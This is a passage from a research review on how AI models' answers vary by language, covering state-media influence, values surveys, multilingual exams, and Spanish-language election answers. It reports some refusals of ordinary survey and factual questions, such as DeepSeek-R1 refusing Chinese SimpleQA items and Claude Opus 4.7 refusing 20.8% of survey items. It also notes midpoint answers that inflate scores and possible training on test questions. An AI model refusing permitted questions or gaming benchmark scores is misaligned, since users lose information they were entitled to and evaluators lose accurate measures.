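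In the fifth study, the team used real questions that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party instead of writing its own. It took 822 from a collection of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, and found the same pattern. The team also sorted a sample of Chinese-language political requests to ChatGPT. Half were for a piece of writing, often a school essay or a work document, and 30% were for information or opinions. A slant in the answers could therefore reach people who read these essays and reports but never used a chatbot.

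The researchers changed only the language of the question, so these audits show that language changes the answer, but not that state media are the reason.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

In the sixth study, Waight and colleagues looked beyond China, at 37 countries that each have at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. They asked four models about 134 political questions per country, in English and in the national language. Where the press was less free, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the government than the English ones. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the national language were about as favourable as the English ones or slightly more critical.

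This is a correlation, and press freedom also tends to go with wealth, the amount of text online and many other factors. The pattern did not appear when the team asked about the United States and China, which rules out one simple alternative, that models write blandly positive answers about everything in languages they know poorly, such as Uzbek.

The team ran most of its audits of commercial models in 2023 and 2024, and the 37-country comparison in early 2025. Companies have since replaced those models. In 2026, the team repeated the work with newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across 38 countries, apparently the original 37 plus China, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Every newer model still gave more pro-government answers about China in Chinese than in English.

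*Cross-National Audit*, the team's description of the new comparison, mentions two changes of method. Six AI models, rather than one as before, judged most of the answers, which reduces noise and probably strengthens the correlation. The team also left out questions that a model refused to answer. GPT-5.5 refused 2.5% of the questions, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, refused 33.6%, and the questions it refused were probably among the most sensitive.

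### State media in other languages

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* describes a dataset, published in October 2026, of 118 million state media articles in 114 languages. Researchers extracted the articles from two open training corpora, identifying them by web address. By this method, state outlets supply only 0.2% of Chinese pages, about an eighth of the share that Waight and colleagues found by matching text. The corpora differ, but the gap fits the finding that official wording mostly reaches a corpus through other people's websites, where a count of publishers misses it.

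State outlets make up a larger share of the text in languages with fewer writers. They supply 8.3% of Turkmen pages, 7.8% of Belarusian and 6.8% of Khmer. Waight and colleagues expect official text to have the most influence where a language has little training data and is spoken mostly in one country. That describes Turkmen much better than Chinese. Uyghur has the highest share in the dataset but was not in their 37-country comparison, which covered only official national languages.

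A high share does not always mean government control. Editorially independent public broadcasters supply 6.8% of Māori pages and 6.4% of Scottish Gaelic pages. Nearly all of Hausa's 7.0% also comes from independent outlets, probably foreign broadcasters such as the BBC, so a model may learn about northern Nigeria partly from reporting produced abroad.

Among English pages from state media, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The jump after mid-2024 happened mostly because independent broadcasters blocked web crawlers. State media of all kinds shrank from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages, so controlled outlets grew only from about 0.14% to 0.18% of all English pages. The result also depends on how outlets are labeled. A 2025 reclassification moved the US government's foreign broadcasters, such as Voice of America, into the controlled group. With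 labels from 2022, the controlled share of state media pages rose from 33% to 82%.

State media can also affect a chatbot's answers outside training, when the chatbot looks up documents before it replies. The study behind the dataset gave four models state media articles and asked them, in several languages, which country each of 251 disputed territories belonged to. When a model read articles only from the country associated with the question's language, its answers differed more from one language to another. Articles in English, which governments publish mainly for foreigners, produced the largest differences. Reading articles from all the claimants made the answers more consistent, but also less likely to agree with Wikipedia, which served as the answer key.

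Some governments publish much more for foreigners than their opponents do. One comparison of Russian and Ukrainian state media included 215,984 English articles from Russia and 4,066 from Ukraine. The Russian outlets wrote that Crimea had "rejoined" Russia, while the Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia had annexed it.

### Which outlets chatbots cite

*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) tested whether AI systems favour state outlets when they cite news. Because popular outlets attract more citations, the study compared each outlet's citations with its share of its country's news traffic. In answers to mostly English questions, none of the five systems typically cited state-controlled outlets more often than expected from their traffic. Microsoft's Copilot cited them about half as often as expected.

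When people asked in their country's own language, however, state-controlled outlets received 1.65 times as many citations as commercial outlets with the same traffic. In the table, a score of 1 means that outlets received as many citations as their traffic predicts.

| Country | State outlets' share of traffic | Citation score, state outlets | Citation score, matched commercial outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
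| Russia | 28.7% | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| China | 16.8% | 1.37 | 0.59 |
| Vietnam | 0.7% | 3.46 | 0.57 |
| All 16 countries | not given | 1.01 | 0.61 |

Overall, state outlets received about as many citations as their traffic predicts, while commercial outlets received fewer, which explains the gap between them. Russian state outlets also received fewer than predicted. Russia and China account for roughly nine in ten citations to state outlets, and Vietnam's high score is based on only 16 citations. Carragher cautions that this part of the data is too limited for firm statistical claims.

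The citation study supports Waight and colleagues' view that the language of the question matters. It cannot show that training data are the cause, because these systems search the web when they answer, and a question in Russian will turn up more Russian pages.

### Other explanations

Some of the gap between languages may reflect sincere opinion, since many Chinese speakers may approve of their government and say so online. In the pretraining experiment, ordinary Chinese web pages made the model's answers more favourable even after the team had removed pages that matched state media. But people wrote many of those pages under censorship, so the experiment cannot separate real approval from missing criticism. Researchers could repeat the training with Chinese text from Taiwan or overseas communities. If that text had no such effect, censorship would be the more likely cause.

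Developers' choices could also account for part of the gap between languages. Post-training relies heavily on English examples, so it might make English answers about governments more cautious or critical while leaving answers in other languages closer to the pretraining data. Waight and colleagues repeated the 37-country comparison with Spanish and Chinese in place of English and got similar results, except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese. A peculiarity of English is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern. A company could also train its model to answer the same way in every language, which would remove the gap without removing the influence of state media.

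Direct control of a developer can have a larger effect than the language of the question. DeepSeek-R1, an earlier model from the same Chinese company, gave more pro-China answers than GPT-4o to 99% of the team's prompts, in English as well as Chinese. Standards from China's internet regulator call for developers to filter training data to control what models write, according to the China Media Project. Filtering and post-training can explain the difference in English more easily than state media in web text can.

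Home bias also appears in models from countries that are not authoritarian. Loaiza (2025) found that five of six models rated press freedom in their home countries more favourably than their ratings of other countries would predict. In contrast, Wang and Suresh found that the language of a prompt mattered more than the developer's nationality, but they were testing which country's rules a model assumes. A developer may have more influence over how a model judges governments.

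Governments of free countries also spread their views. In the 118-million-article dataset, the United States supplies more English-language state media pages than any other country, and private newspapers quote officials every day. A model's answers in English are therefore not a neutral baseline. An audit that compares answers in two languages measures the difference between them, so it would miss any bias they share.

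Official text can also make a model more useful. Waight and colleagues ran a small study of 41 childhood and other vaccine schedules, which differ between countries. The results suggest that health authorities' published text shapes models' answers much as state media do, especially where a language is spoken mostly in one country. A parent who asks when a child's next vaccination is due wants the national schedule, so a model that repeats the government's text gives the right answer.

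## Whose values models express

Favourability towards a government is one narrow kind of opinion. To compare models with whole populations on religion, family, work or trust, researchers use social science questionnaires. The most widely used is the World Values Survey, whose latest wave of interviews, from 2017 to 2022, covered representative samples in more than 60 countries and territories.

### From a questionnaire to a distance

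Researchers first choose survey questions that make sense for a model. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) dropped questions about the respondent's own health, life satisfaction and neighbourhood, which left 101. The model then receives each question with the survey's answer options.

People in the same country choose different answers to a question, so many studies also need a distribution of answers from the model. In *Whose Values Prevail?*, Qi, Papyshev and colleagues (2025) used the probabilities that the model assigned to the options. Other teams ask the model the same question many times and count its answers.

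Suppose the survey asks whether university matters more for boys than for girls, and the answers are as follows. All the figures are invented.

| Answer | Model | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| Agree | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Disagree | 30% | 40% | 20% |
| Strongly disagree | 60% | 30% | 10% |

Qi and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of steps answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. The calculation compares running totals of the shares, starting from the top of the table. The model's running totals are 0, 10 and 40%, and Country A's are 10, 30 and 70%. The gaps are 10, 20 and 30 points, which add up to 60 points, or 0.6 steps. Dividing by three, the largest possible move, gives a distance of 0.20. For Country B the gaps are 40, 60 and 50 points, so the distance is 0.50.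 Averaging over all the questions gives one distance per country.

The result shows which populations a model's answers resemble, but not why.

### Which countries fit best

Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan used the label WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) in 2010 for the narrow group of societies that supplied most of psychology's research subjects. In 2023 Atari and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Which Humans?*. According to Qi and colleagues, the paper argued that text from WEIRD societies dominates the training data and so shapes the models' answers.

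In the same year, Durmus and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built GlobalOpinionQA, a test that combines questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center. *Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026) reports that this and similar studies found that models' answers resembled those of people in the United States and other Western countries. Naming another country in the prompt moved the answers only part of the way towards that country's, and the model sometimes justified them with stereotypes.

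WEIRD combines five traits that tend to occur together, so a correlation with the combination doesn't show which traits matter. Qi and colleagues tried to separate them for GPT-3.5 Instruct, an older OpenAI model, using 47 questions and 64 countries and territories. Each trait alone correlated with a better fit. In a regression with all five, only national income and being Western remained statistically significant, and income had the stronger link. Russia and the richer parts of East Asia fitted fairly well without being Western. Studies that compare only the West with East Asia may therefore miss the populations that fit worst.

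*Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-3, BLOOM and Qwen, and found that their answers were more strongly linked to democracy than to wealth. Zhou and colleagues ranked countries by how closely a model's answers matched each country's, then compared that ranking with one for each WEIRD trait. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, democracy scored between 0.30 and 0.42, and income between 0.15 and 0.18. The finding that wealth is the best predictor comes from one old model and one block of questions. Zhou and colleagues covered a much wider range of topics, including politics and security, which might explain why democracy mattered more.

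Better evidence on wealth comes from comparing people within countries. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) of Ghent University put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek. They asked each question 20 times in English and kept each model's most common answer. They then scored how close each model's answers were to those of each of 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel.

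On average, the models' answers were closer to those of people who had more education, lived comfortably on their income and were less religious. Muslims had the lowest average score of any social group. Among countries, Sweden had the highest score and Bulgaria the lowest, a difference of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference between people who lived comfortably and those who found it hardest to get by was 0.04.

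A respondent's country alone explained between 7.3% and 27.8% of the variation in individual scores, depending on the model. Fifteen social characteristics, such as age, income and religion, together explained about as much or less. When Wightman and colleagues reweighted the samples so that every country had a similar social mix, the gaps between countries barely shrank. Bulgaria's low score therefore doesn't simply reflect a larger share of poor or religious respondents, though living in a poorer country might still matter.

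The choice of questions matters too. For most of the models, country explained much less when Wightman and colleagues used only the 21 questions about basic personal values. The full list also covers gay rights, climate change and European unification, and national politics and media probably have more influence on views about these issues.

### Does more data bring a better fit?

Qi and colleagues found no correlation between the number of internet users in a country and how closely models match its values. We would expect one if a population's share of the training data determined the match, because internet users write the text. The percentage of people online also did not explain why models match rich or Western countries better.

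Qi and colleagues measured internet freedom using ratings from Freedom House, an American non-profit, which cover obstacles to access, limits on content and violations of users' rights. Their estimates imply that internet freedom accounts for about a quarter of the link between income and fit, and about a third of the link between being Western and fit. That would make sense if a model learns less about what people think from censored text. But the ratings are only a stand-in for the training data, and the well-matched group of East Asian countries and Russia did not have especially high ratings.

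Within Europe, people who spent the most time online fitted the models better than average, as one would expect if they had written more of the text. But Wightman and colleagues could not explain why people who spent the least time online, and who probably wrote very little of the text, also fitted better than average.

In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested whether models that are better at a language also match its speakers' values more closely. They asked each model, in English, Danish, Dutch or Portuguese, to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic, rather than to give its own opinion. They counted the answers for and against, then compared the balance with real survey results.

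For Google's Gemma models, language skill and fit rose together in all four languages. For OpenAI's models, they clearly rose together only in English, and in Dutch the more skilled models fitted worse. The Olmo models also showed no consistent pattern. Language skill predicted a model's fit less well than how consistently the model gave the same balance of opinion when asked again. Some of the apparent differences between models may therefore be noise.

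Studies disagree about how much the language of the question helps a model match a population's opinions. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that it can significantly steer a model towards a country's opinions. Wedgwood and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 in seven languages and found that changing the language changed the answers but hardly improved the match, and made it slightly worse for three of the four models. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that models gave mostly secular answers that favoured self-expression in every language except Hindi, in which some models became more traditional.

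Wedgwood and colleagues had more success when they asked GPT-5.4 to predict how a person from a given country would answer. The model's average distance from that country's real answers fell from 0.34 to 0.27. Asking it to pretend to be such a person helped less, and telling it that the user came from the country hardly helped at all. Gemini and Qwen3 showed much the same pattern, while Claude improved by about the same small amount with all three prompts.

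The gains were large for Jordan, Egypt, India and China, and for topics such as religion and gender roles. The models had evidently learned something about these populations that did not show in their default answers, so a poor default fit on such topics does not mean that the information was missing from the training data. Trust in institutions and views on democracy remained hard to predict, so the models may lack information about them.

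### Models built outside the West

There is little evidence that locally built models fit local people better, though developers and governments often argue that a country needs its own model to preserve its values. *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Western models put "Autonomy" first while Chinese models favour "Harmony". This finding fits a familiar picture of the two cultures, but it compares the models with each other, not with what people in China want.

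*Benchmarking Multi-National Value Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer, with statements that represent the values of five countries. On multiple-choice questions, a small Chinese model, Qwen2.5, scored 0.89 for China and 0.78 for the United States. Meta's similarly sized, post-trained Llama 3.1 scored 0.91 and 0.87, slightly ahead even on Chinese values. On a second measure, each model did better than the other on its own country's statements, but any home advantage across the two measures is small.

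The ten models in the Ghent study aligned best with similar groups of Europeans, regardless of where their developers were based. DeepSeek's models, like the American and French ones, generally matched the values of educated and well-off respondents more closely.

Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, recruited more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They compared the participants' answers with those of general models, regional models and models fine-tuned on cultural data. Describing the culture or the person in the prompt brought the answers of all three kinds of model closer to the participants' answers. Even then, a random subset of a country's participants matched the country's full sample much more closely than the models did.

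There seem to be no comparable tests of Indian or Gulf models against local opinion. There is indirect evidence about Falcon 2, which a government-backed institute in Abu Dhabi developed and trained mostly on English web pages. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev et al., 2025) reports that Falcon 2's answers to European policy questions leaned in much the same direction as those of the American model Olmo 3. A Gulf developer that trains on the English-language web may end up with a model much like an American one.

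### Text, raters and written rules

A model's values can come from its pretraining text, from the people who rate its answers, or from rules that its developer writes. Ceron and colleagues studied the first source in three open model families, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They sampled about 145,000 to 474,000 English documents from each dataset and used two language models to label them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. On average, 5.4% of the pretraining documents and 2.5% of the post-training documents leaned left or right.

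They then measured the models' own positions with 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries. The statements covered eight policy areas, such as welfare, migration and the environment. A separate classifier scored the training documents on the same eight areas. The last column below shows the correlation between the two sets of scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Training data | Model | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one | Correlation with the model's positions |
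|---|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining data | Olmo 3 | 1.8 | 0.92 |
| Pretraining data | Falcon 2 | 2.3 | 0.88 |
| Pretraining data | Pythia | 2.6 | 0.66 |
| Example dialogues | Olmo 3 | 6.3 | 0.96 |
| Preference data | Olmo 3 | 4.5 | 0.93 |

Olmo's political positions were already visible before post-training, which suggests that later raters did not create them. But each correlation between a model's positions and its training data rests on only eight policy areas, and Pythia's is not statistically significant. The pretraining datasets also had nearly identical political profiles, with an average correlation of 0.96. Olmo's positions would therefore probably match Falcon's training data almost as well as its own, so the match alone does not show that Olmo's training data caused them.

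Raters can change a model, as Ali and colleagues showed by fine-tuning on the ratings of different groups. In ordinary use, though, ratings may carry less information about values than one would expect. Yao and colleagues examined the reasons people gave for preferring one chatbot answer to another in conversations about values or controversial topics from PRISM, a public collection. Even in these conversations, only 11.4% of the comments mentioned agreement with the answer's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% factual accuracy. People did not cite values more often when the two answers differed most in the values they expressed. A company that hired raters in Jakarta could therefore learn mostly which answers they found useful, and less about their values.

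Written rules are the most direct way for a developer to choose a model's values. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, the developer writes a list of principles, and an AI model uses them to criticise and compare answers during training. The public surveys in this section never vary the rules alone, so they cannot measure how much the rules matter.

Base models do not normally decline to answer a survey, so refusals hint at the influence of post-training. In the Ghent study, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 20.8% of the time and DeepSeek V4 only 1.2%. The companies' post-training choices are a likelier cause of that difference than their web text, and many of the refused questions concerned controversial topics or particular institutions. Yet the models' answers fitted much the same groups of Europeans, which is easier to explain by the text that the companies have in common.

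### Problems with questionnaires

People seldom ask a chatbot for a number from one to five. Asseri and Asseri cite Röttger and colleagues, who found in 2024 that models can give different opinions when they have to choose an option than when they answer freely. Small changes to the prompt can also change the answer.

Rystrøm and colleagues measured the instability by asking the models the same questions in different wordings. When they resampled people's answers to the World Values Survey, the samples correlated with each other at 0.66 to 0.84, depending on the country. The models' repeated answers were less consistent than those samples, especially in languages other than English.

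Scoring can also reward evasive answers. In the Ghent study, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large had the highest overall scores, and both tended to choose the middle of the scale. On a five-point scale, the middle answer is never more than two steps from anyone's view. Wightman and colleagues checked for this kind of effect and concluded that it did not explain their main findings, though it may have contributed to some patterns. Even so, a high score may not mean that a model represents people well.

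Another problem is that a model may have learned the World Values Survey's published answers, since the survey is decades old and its questions and results are widely available online. This is one reason Wightman and colleagues used a European survey from 2023 and 2024.

Researchers have responded by deliberately varying the wording. Ceron and colleagues collected 2,160 answers to each statement, using paraphrases, negations and different instructions. Asseri and Asseri put 24 questions about work and life to JEV, a model that gives a probability for each option and never writes text. They asked in English and Arabic, using eight request designs. One reversed the order of the options, and another described the respondent in the third person.

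With no respondent described, JEV's answers were closer to those it gave for imaginary Americans than to those it gave for imaginary Saudis in 15 of the 16 combinations of design and language. The exception was the third-person design in Arabic, where its default answers fell about halfway between the two. This consistency is good evidence that the lean is not just an effect of wording. But calling the default answers American would be an exaggeration, since they also differed from the American answers in other ways. The comparison also relies on JEV's own imitations of Americans and Saudis, which were partly wrong. In Arabic, the gap between the two imitations was only 62% as large as the gap in published scores, measured along the same direction.

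Even a carefully worded questionnaire can be a poor guide to what people will prioritize in a particular situation. Yao and colleagues had participants fill in a standard values questionnaire and then rank the values that mattered in realistic situations, such as a family conflict. The questionnaire answers correctly predicted which of two values a person would rank higher 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that matches a country's survey answers may therefore still give advice that people there find strange.

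### Is the average the right target?

Country comparisons use a population's typical answers as the target. In Yao and colleagues' survey data, demographic groups within a culture differed nearly as much as cultures differed from each other (0.31 against 0.35 on the same measure). *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* also found wide disagreement within each country. Matching the average Singaporean answer more closely could therefore move a model further from the views of many Singaporeans.

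Imitating a population tends to hide this disagreement. When Yao and colleagues had models answer as members of a culture, the answers varied less than those of real people. They were usually closer to the answers of adults under 45 than to those of older adults, and closer to what participants thought their community believed than to what participants believed themselves. In Singapore, the models' answers matched the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities better than smaller groups such as Eurasians. A company that used such imitations to make up for missing data would again leave out some of the people missing from that data.

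Sometimes the majority's view harms part of the population. One World Values Survey question asks whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife. According to Zhou and colleagues, 91% of New Zealanders answered "never", compared with 23% of people in Tajikistan. A model that always answers "never" represents Tajikistan badly by the usual measure.

Zhou and colleagues therefore also checked models' survey answers against human rights charters. Three AI models decided by majority vote whether each answer breached an article. In a sample of 150 answers, these verdicts matched human ones 91% of the time. The second column below shows how strongly each model's fit with a country correlated with whether that country is Western. The ASEAN declaration is the human rights charter of Southeast Asian states.

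| Model | Link with being Western | Breaches of the Universal Declaration | Breaches of the ASEAN declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9% | 13.5% |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6% | 14.2% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2 to 4% more likely to breach human rights. Those figures match the percentage-point differences between these models and GPT-4. But GPT-3.5, which was at least as WEIRD as GPT-4 on most counts, had almost the same breach rate as Qwen under the Universal Declaration and the highest rate under the ASEAN declaration. The comparison covers five models that differ in many other ways, so it is weak evidence that a developer must choose between representing more cultures and respecting rights.

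Some of the breaches are also doubtful. GPT-4 and BLOOM were marked down for saying that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running in elections, which describes a violation without approving of it. Other examples are more worrying, such as agreeing that a man who cannot father children is not a real man.

Zhou and colleagues suggest writing human rights principles into a model's rules, though they expect this to solve only part of the problem. Such rules would limit what a model recommends, whatever the local majority thinks, but the model could still describe the majority's views accurately. It should give a researcher the real figures on how people in Tajikistan answered the question about wife-beating, but its answer to a woman there who asks whether her husband was right to hit her should not depend on those figures.

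## How models perform in different languages

Exam questions, unlike questions about values, have correct answers, so researchers can use them to measure directly whether a model answers less accurately in one language than in another. The strongest models now score almost as well in most widely spoken languages as in English. Larger gaps remain for languages with little text, for questions about local life, and in some free chatbots.

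### Scores on translated exams

To compare a model's performance across languages, developers usually start with MMLU, an English multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. OpenAI uses professional translations of it into 14 languages. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, answered about 84% of the questions correctly in Spanish and about 62% in Yoruba, which has tens of millions of speakers, mostly in Nigeria. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored about 91% in Spanish and 81% in Yoruba. It scored about 88% in Swahili, so Yoruba was by then the clear exception among the 14 languages.

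The gap between Spanish and Yoruba fell from about 22 points to 10, partly because a model that already scores 84% has little room to improve. The ratio of errors fell less. GPT-4o made about 2.4 times as many mistakes in Yoruba as in Spanish, and GPT-5 still made about 2.1 times as many.

Scores have since risen further. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. In Hacker News' *System Card*, an online discussion of the report, a reader listed the multilingual results: 93.2% on Global-MMLU, a version of the exam in 42 languages; 92.9% on MILU, a test in Indian languages; and 90.5% on INCLUDE, which uses local exams from many countries.

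An average over many languages can hide a bad result in one of them. If a model scored 94% in 41 languages and 60% in a 42nd, its average would still be 93.2%. Most languages are missing from such tests. LILT, a translation company, writes that performance drops significantly outside the top 20 languages. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but the Yoruba scores are consistent with its claim.

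### What a translated exam measures

As with the Belebele reading test, a high score on a translated exam does not show that a model knows anything about the places where people speak the language. A model could score very well in Yoruba and still be little help to someone with a legal problem in Lagos.

Annotators for Global-MMLU, a 2024 study led by Cohere Labs, labelled 2,850 questions from the original MMLU exam and found that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture or region. Of the questions that required geographic knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe.

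The team published those 28% of questions as a "culturally sensitive" subset. The name is easy to misread because the questions are translations, mostly about Western culture, so a high score in Hindi means the model can discuss the West in Hindi. The subset is still useful because model rankings changed more from language to language on these questions than on the rest, so a leaderboard that combines both sets can hide differences between models.

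Translation errors can also make a model look worse than it is. A model may get a badly translated question wrong even if it could answer a good translation correctly, and good translators are harder to find for languages with few speakers.

Locally written exams avoid both problems. MILU draws partly on regional and state exams in India. When it appeared in 2024, GPT-4o scored highest, at just over 70%, so Anthropic's 92.9% is a large improvement on questions that Indian examiners wrote. But exams test textbook knowledge, and in a multiple-choice question the model only has to recognise the right answer.

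OpenAI's IndQA, published in November 2025, is much harder than the translated MMLU. It has 2,278 questions in 12 languages on subjects such as food, law, literature and religion. OpenAI recruited 261 experts in India to write the questions and the criteria for grading free-form answers. GPT-5 scored 34.9% on IndQA, compared with about 90% on the translated MMLU in Hindi.

For IndQA, OpenAI kept only questions that most of its best models had failed to answer well, so the scores had to be low. Questions about everyday life in Ohio, chosen in the same way, would also produce low scores. The difference between 90% and 34.9% therefore doesn't measure how much Indian knowledge the model lacks. The questions also differ between languages, so IndQA can't be used to tell whether a model is better in Tamil than in Bengali. It is best suited to measuring whether later models improve.

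### Election questions in English and Spanish

In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested models under conditions closer to ordinary use than an exam. They did the study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation. In June 2026 they asked six models 15 practical questions about how to vote in each of ten American states. They asked each question in English and in Spanish, with web search switched on, and compared the answers with official rules.

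An answer passed if it was accurate, up to date and complete enough to act on. The pass rate was 71% in English and 55% in Spanish.

| Model | Passed in English | Drop in Spanish (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | more than 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 24 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 23 |

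Each model answered each question once, so the figures for single models are rough. GPT-5.5's drop is about 11 answers out of 150, some of which could be chance. The overall gap is based on 900 answers in each language and is much too large to be chance. The states were a hard test, since de la Fuente and colleagues chose them partly for recent changes in their election rules. They tested five of the six models through developers' interfaces rather than the public apps, which may behave differently.

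Nearly two-thirds of the decline came from incomplete answers. The Spanish answer would get the main point right but leave out a deadline or the fact that a voter without identification could cast a provisional ballot. Outdated or wrong answers rose from 12% to 18%. Literal translation also caused errors, such as confusing polling places with county election offices. Only 42% of Spanish answers passed on the simple question of whether one can vote by mail, 35 points fewer than in English.

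One likely cause of the gap between English and Spanish answers is that the models sometimes answered without searching. Only a third of the answers without any citation were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. Missing training data is a poor explanation for most of the gap, because a model that gives a deadline in English but omits it in Spanish has access to that information. The models also cited much the same mix of sources in both languages, mostly government websites.

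The share of a state's people who speak Spanish was not strongly linked to how complete the answers were. Spanish speakers in Minnesota got passing answers only half the time, compared with 77% for English speakers, even though Spanish is among the best-represented languages on the web.

Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* describes an earlier test that also found a gap. In 2024, journalists and researchers put 25 election questions to five leading models. Fortune (2024) reported that more than half of the Spanish answers contained incorrect information, compared with 43% of the English ones. When asked about voter fraud, Google's Gemini began its English answer by explaining that fraud was extremely rare, while its Spanish answer listed ways to root it out. The two tests used different questions and scoring, so comparing them cannot show how much the models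 improved in between, but the later test still found a gap after two years of new models.

### Safeguards

De la Fuente and colleagues also asked leading questions that contained false or disputed claims, such as claims about voting machines or noncitizen voters. The models rejected the claim about as often in Spanish (89% of answers) as in English (91%). Journalists had already debunked many of these claims, so the models probably had plenty of material to draw on. But the Spanish answers referred people to official sources less often (69% of the time, compared with 81% in English) and introduced new false claims about twice as often, though this was rare in both languages.

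Safeguards against dangerous requests also vary by language. Joint tests by national AI safety institutes, published in 2025, found that models' safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English, though the difference depended on the language and the kind of harm. The institutes also found that automated grading was not reliable enough in every language to replace human reviewers. A developer that relies on it could miss problems in the languages where safeguards are weakest.

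### Chinese models on Chinese questions

China offers an unusually direct test of the claim about one-way data flows. Chinese developers can use the open Western web as well as domestic platforms that foreign developers have limited access to. If access to data determines how accurately a model answers factual questions, Chinese models should outperform American models on questions about China and roughly match them in English.

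In November 2024, researchers at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, published Chinese SimpleQA, a test of 3,000 short factual questions in Chinese that follows the design of OpenAI's English test, SimpleQA. In the first results, an American model, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored highest with 63.8%, just ahead of ByteDance's Doubao with 61.9%. But Chinese culture is only one of the test's six topics. The leading Chinese models generally did better than OpenAI's on that topic, while o1-preview's strength was in science. The overall score is therefore a poor measure of local knowledge unless it is broken down by topic.

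By July 2025 the Chinese models were ahead overall. Alibaba published these scores when it released a new version of its Qwen3 model:

| Model | Developer's country | SimpleQA (English) | Chinese SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | United States | 40.3% | 60.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | United States | 22.8% | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 27.2% | 71.1% |
| Kimi K2 | China | 31.0% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3, new version | China | 54.3% | 84.3% |

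All three Chinese models beat both American ones in Chinese, as the claim predicts. The English results are mixed, with DeepSeek and Kimi scoring well below GPT-4o and Qwen3 well above it. The two columns can't be compared because OpenAI, when building the English test, selected questions that its own models had got wrong.

Qwen3's result calls for some caution. Just three months earlier, the previous version, with the same number of parameters, had scored 12.2% in English. Better training data could explain part of the jump, but so could training on the test questions or very similar text. Alibaba also ran the comparison itself, on a test its own researchers had written, and left out OpenAI's reasoning models, which did better in English than GPT-4o.

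The election test provides newer evidence about performance in English, and it comes from outside the industry. With the help of web search, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, did about as well on American voting rules as the models from Anthropic, xAI and Meta, but much worse than those from OpenAI and Google. It was also the most likely to rely on old information, which affected 20% of its English answers.

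It is less clear that closed Chinese platforms explain Chinese models' lead in Chinese. A fact with one short, undisputed answer usually appears on some public page that a foreign developer could also collect. Chinese companies may train on more Chinese text and put more effort into checking it, because most of their customers are in China. A better test would ask about things people discuss mainly on WeChat or in local apps, such as how to get a child into a particular city's schools.

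A model can also refuse to give facts it has learned. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, scored 63.7% on Chinese SimpleQA, below V3's 68.0% in the same comparison. DeepSeek attributed this to safety training, which had made R1 refuse some questions, and wrote that R1 would have scored over 70% without it. Chinese users may thus have a model that contains more information about their country than foreign models do but gives them less of it, at least on sensitive subjects.

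### Why one sentence costs six times as much in Amharic

An answer in one language may cost far more than an equally good answer in another, because companies that build products on a commercial model usually pay for each token, and the number of tokens depends on the language. Marketplace's *The hidden cost of using AI in another language* (2026) repeats an example from the Coalition for Language Equity in AI Research (CLEAR), a group of organisations that LILT helped to found: "People should benefit from AI, regardless of the language they speak." This sentence takes 13 tokens in English, which matches its number of words and punctuation marks. It takes 26 in Malayalam, a language of southern India, and 78 in Amharic, which is spoken in Ethiopia.

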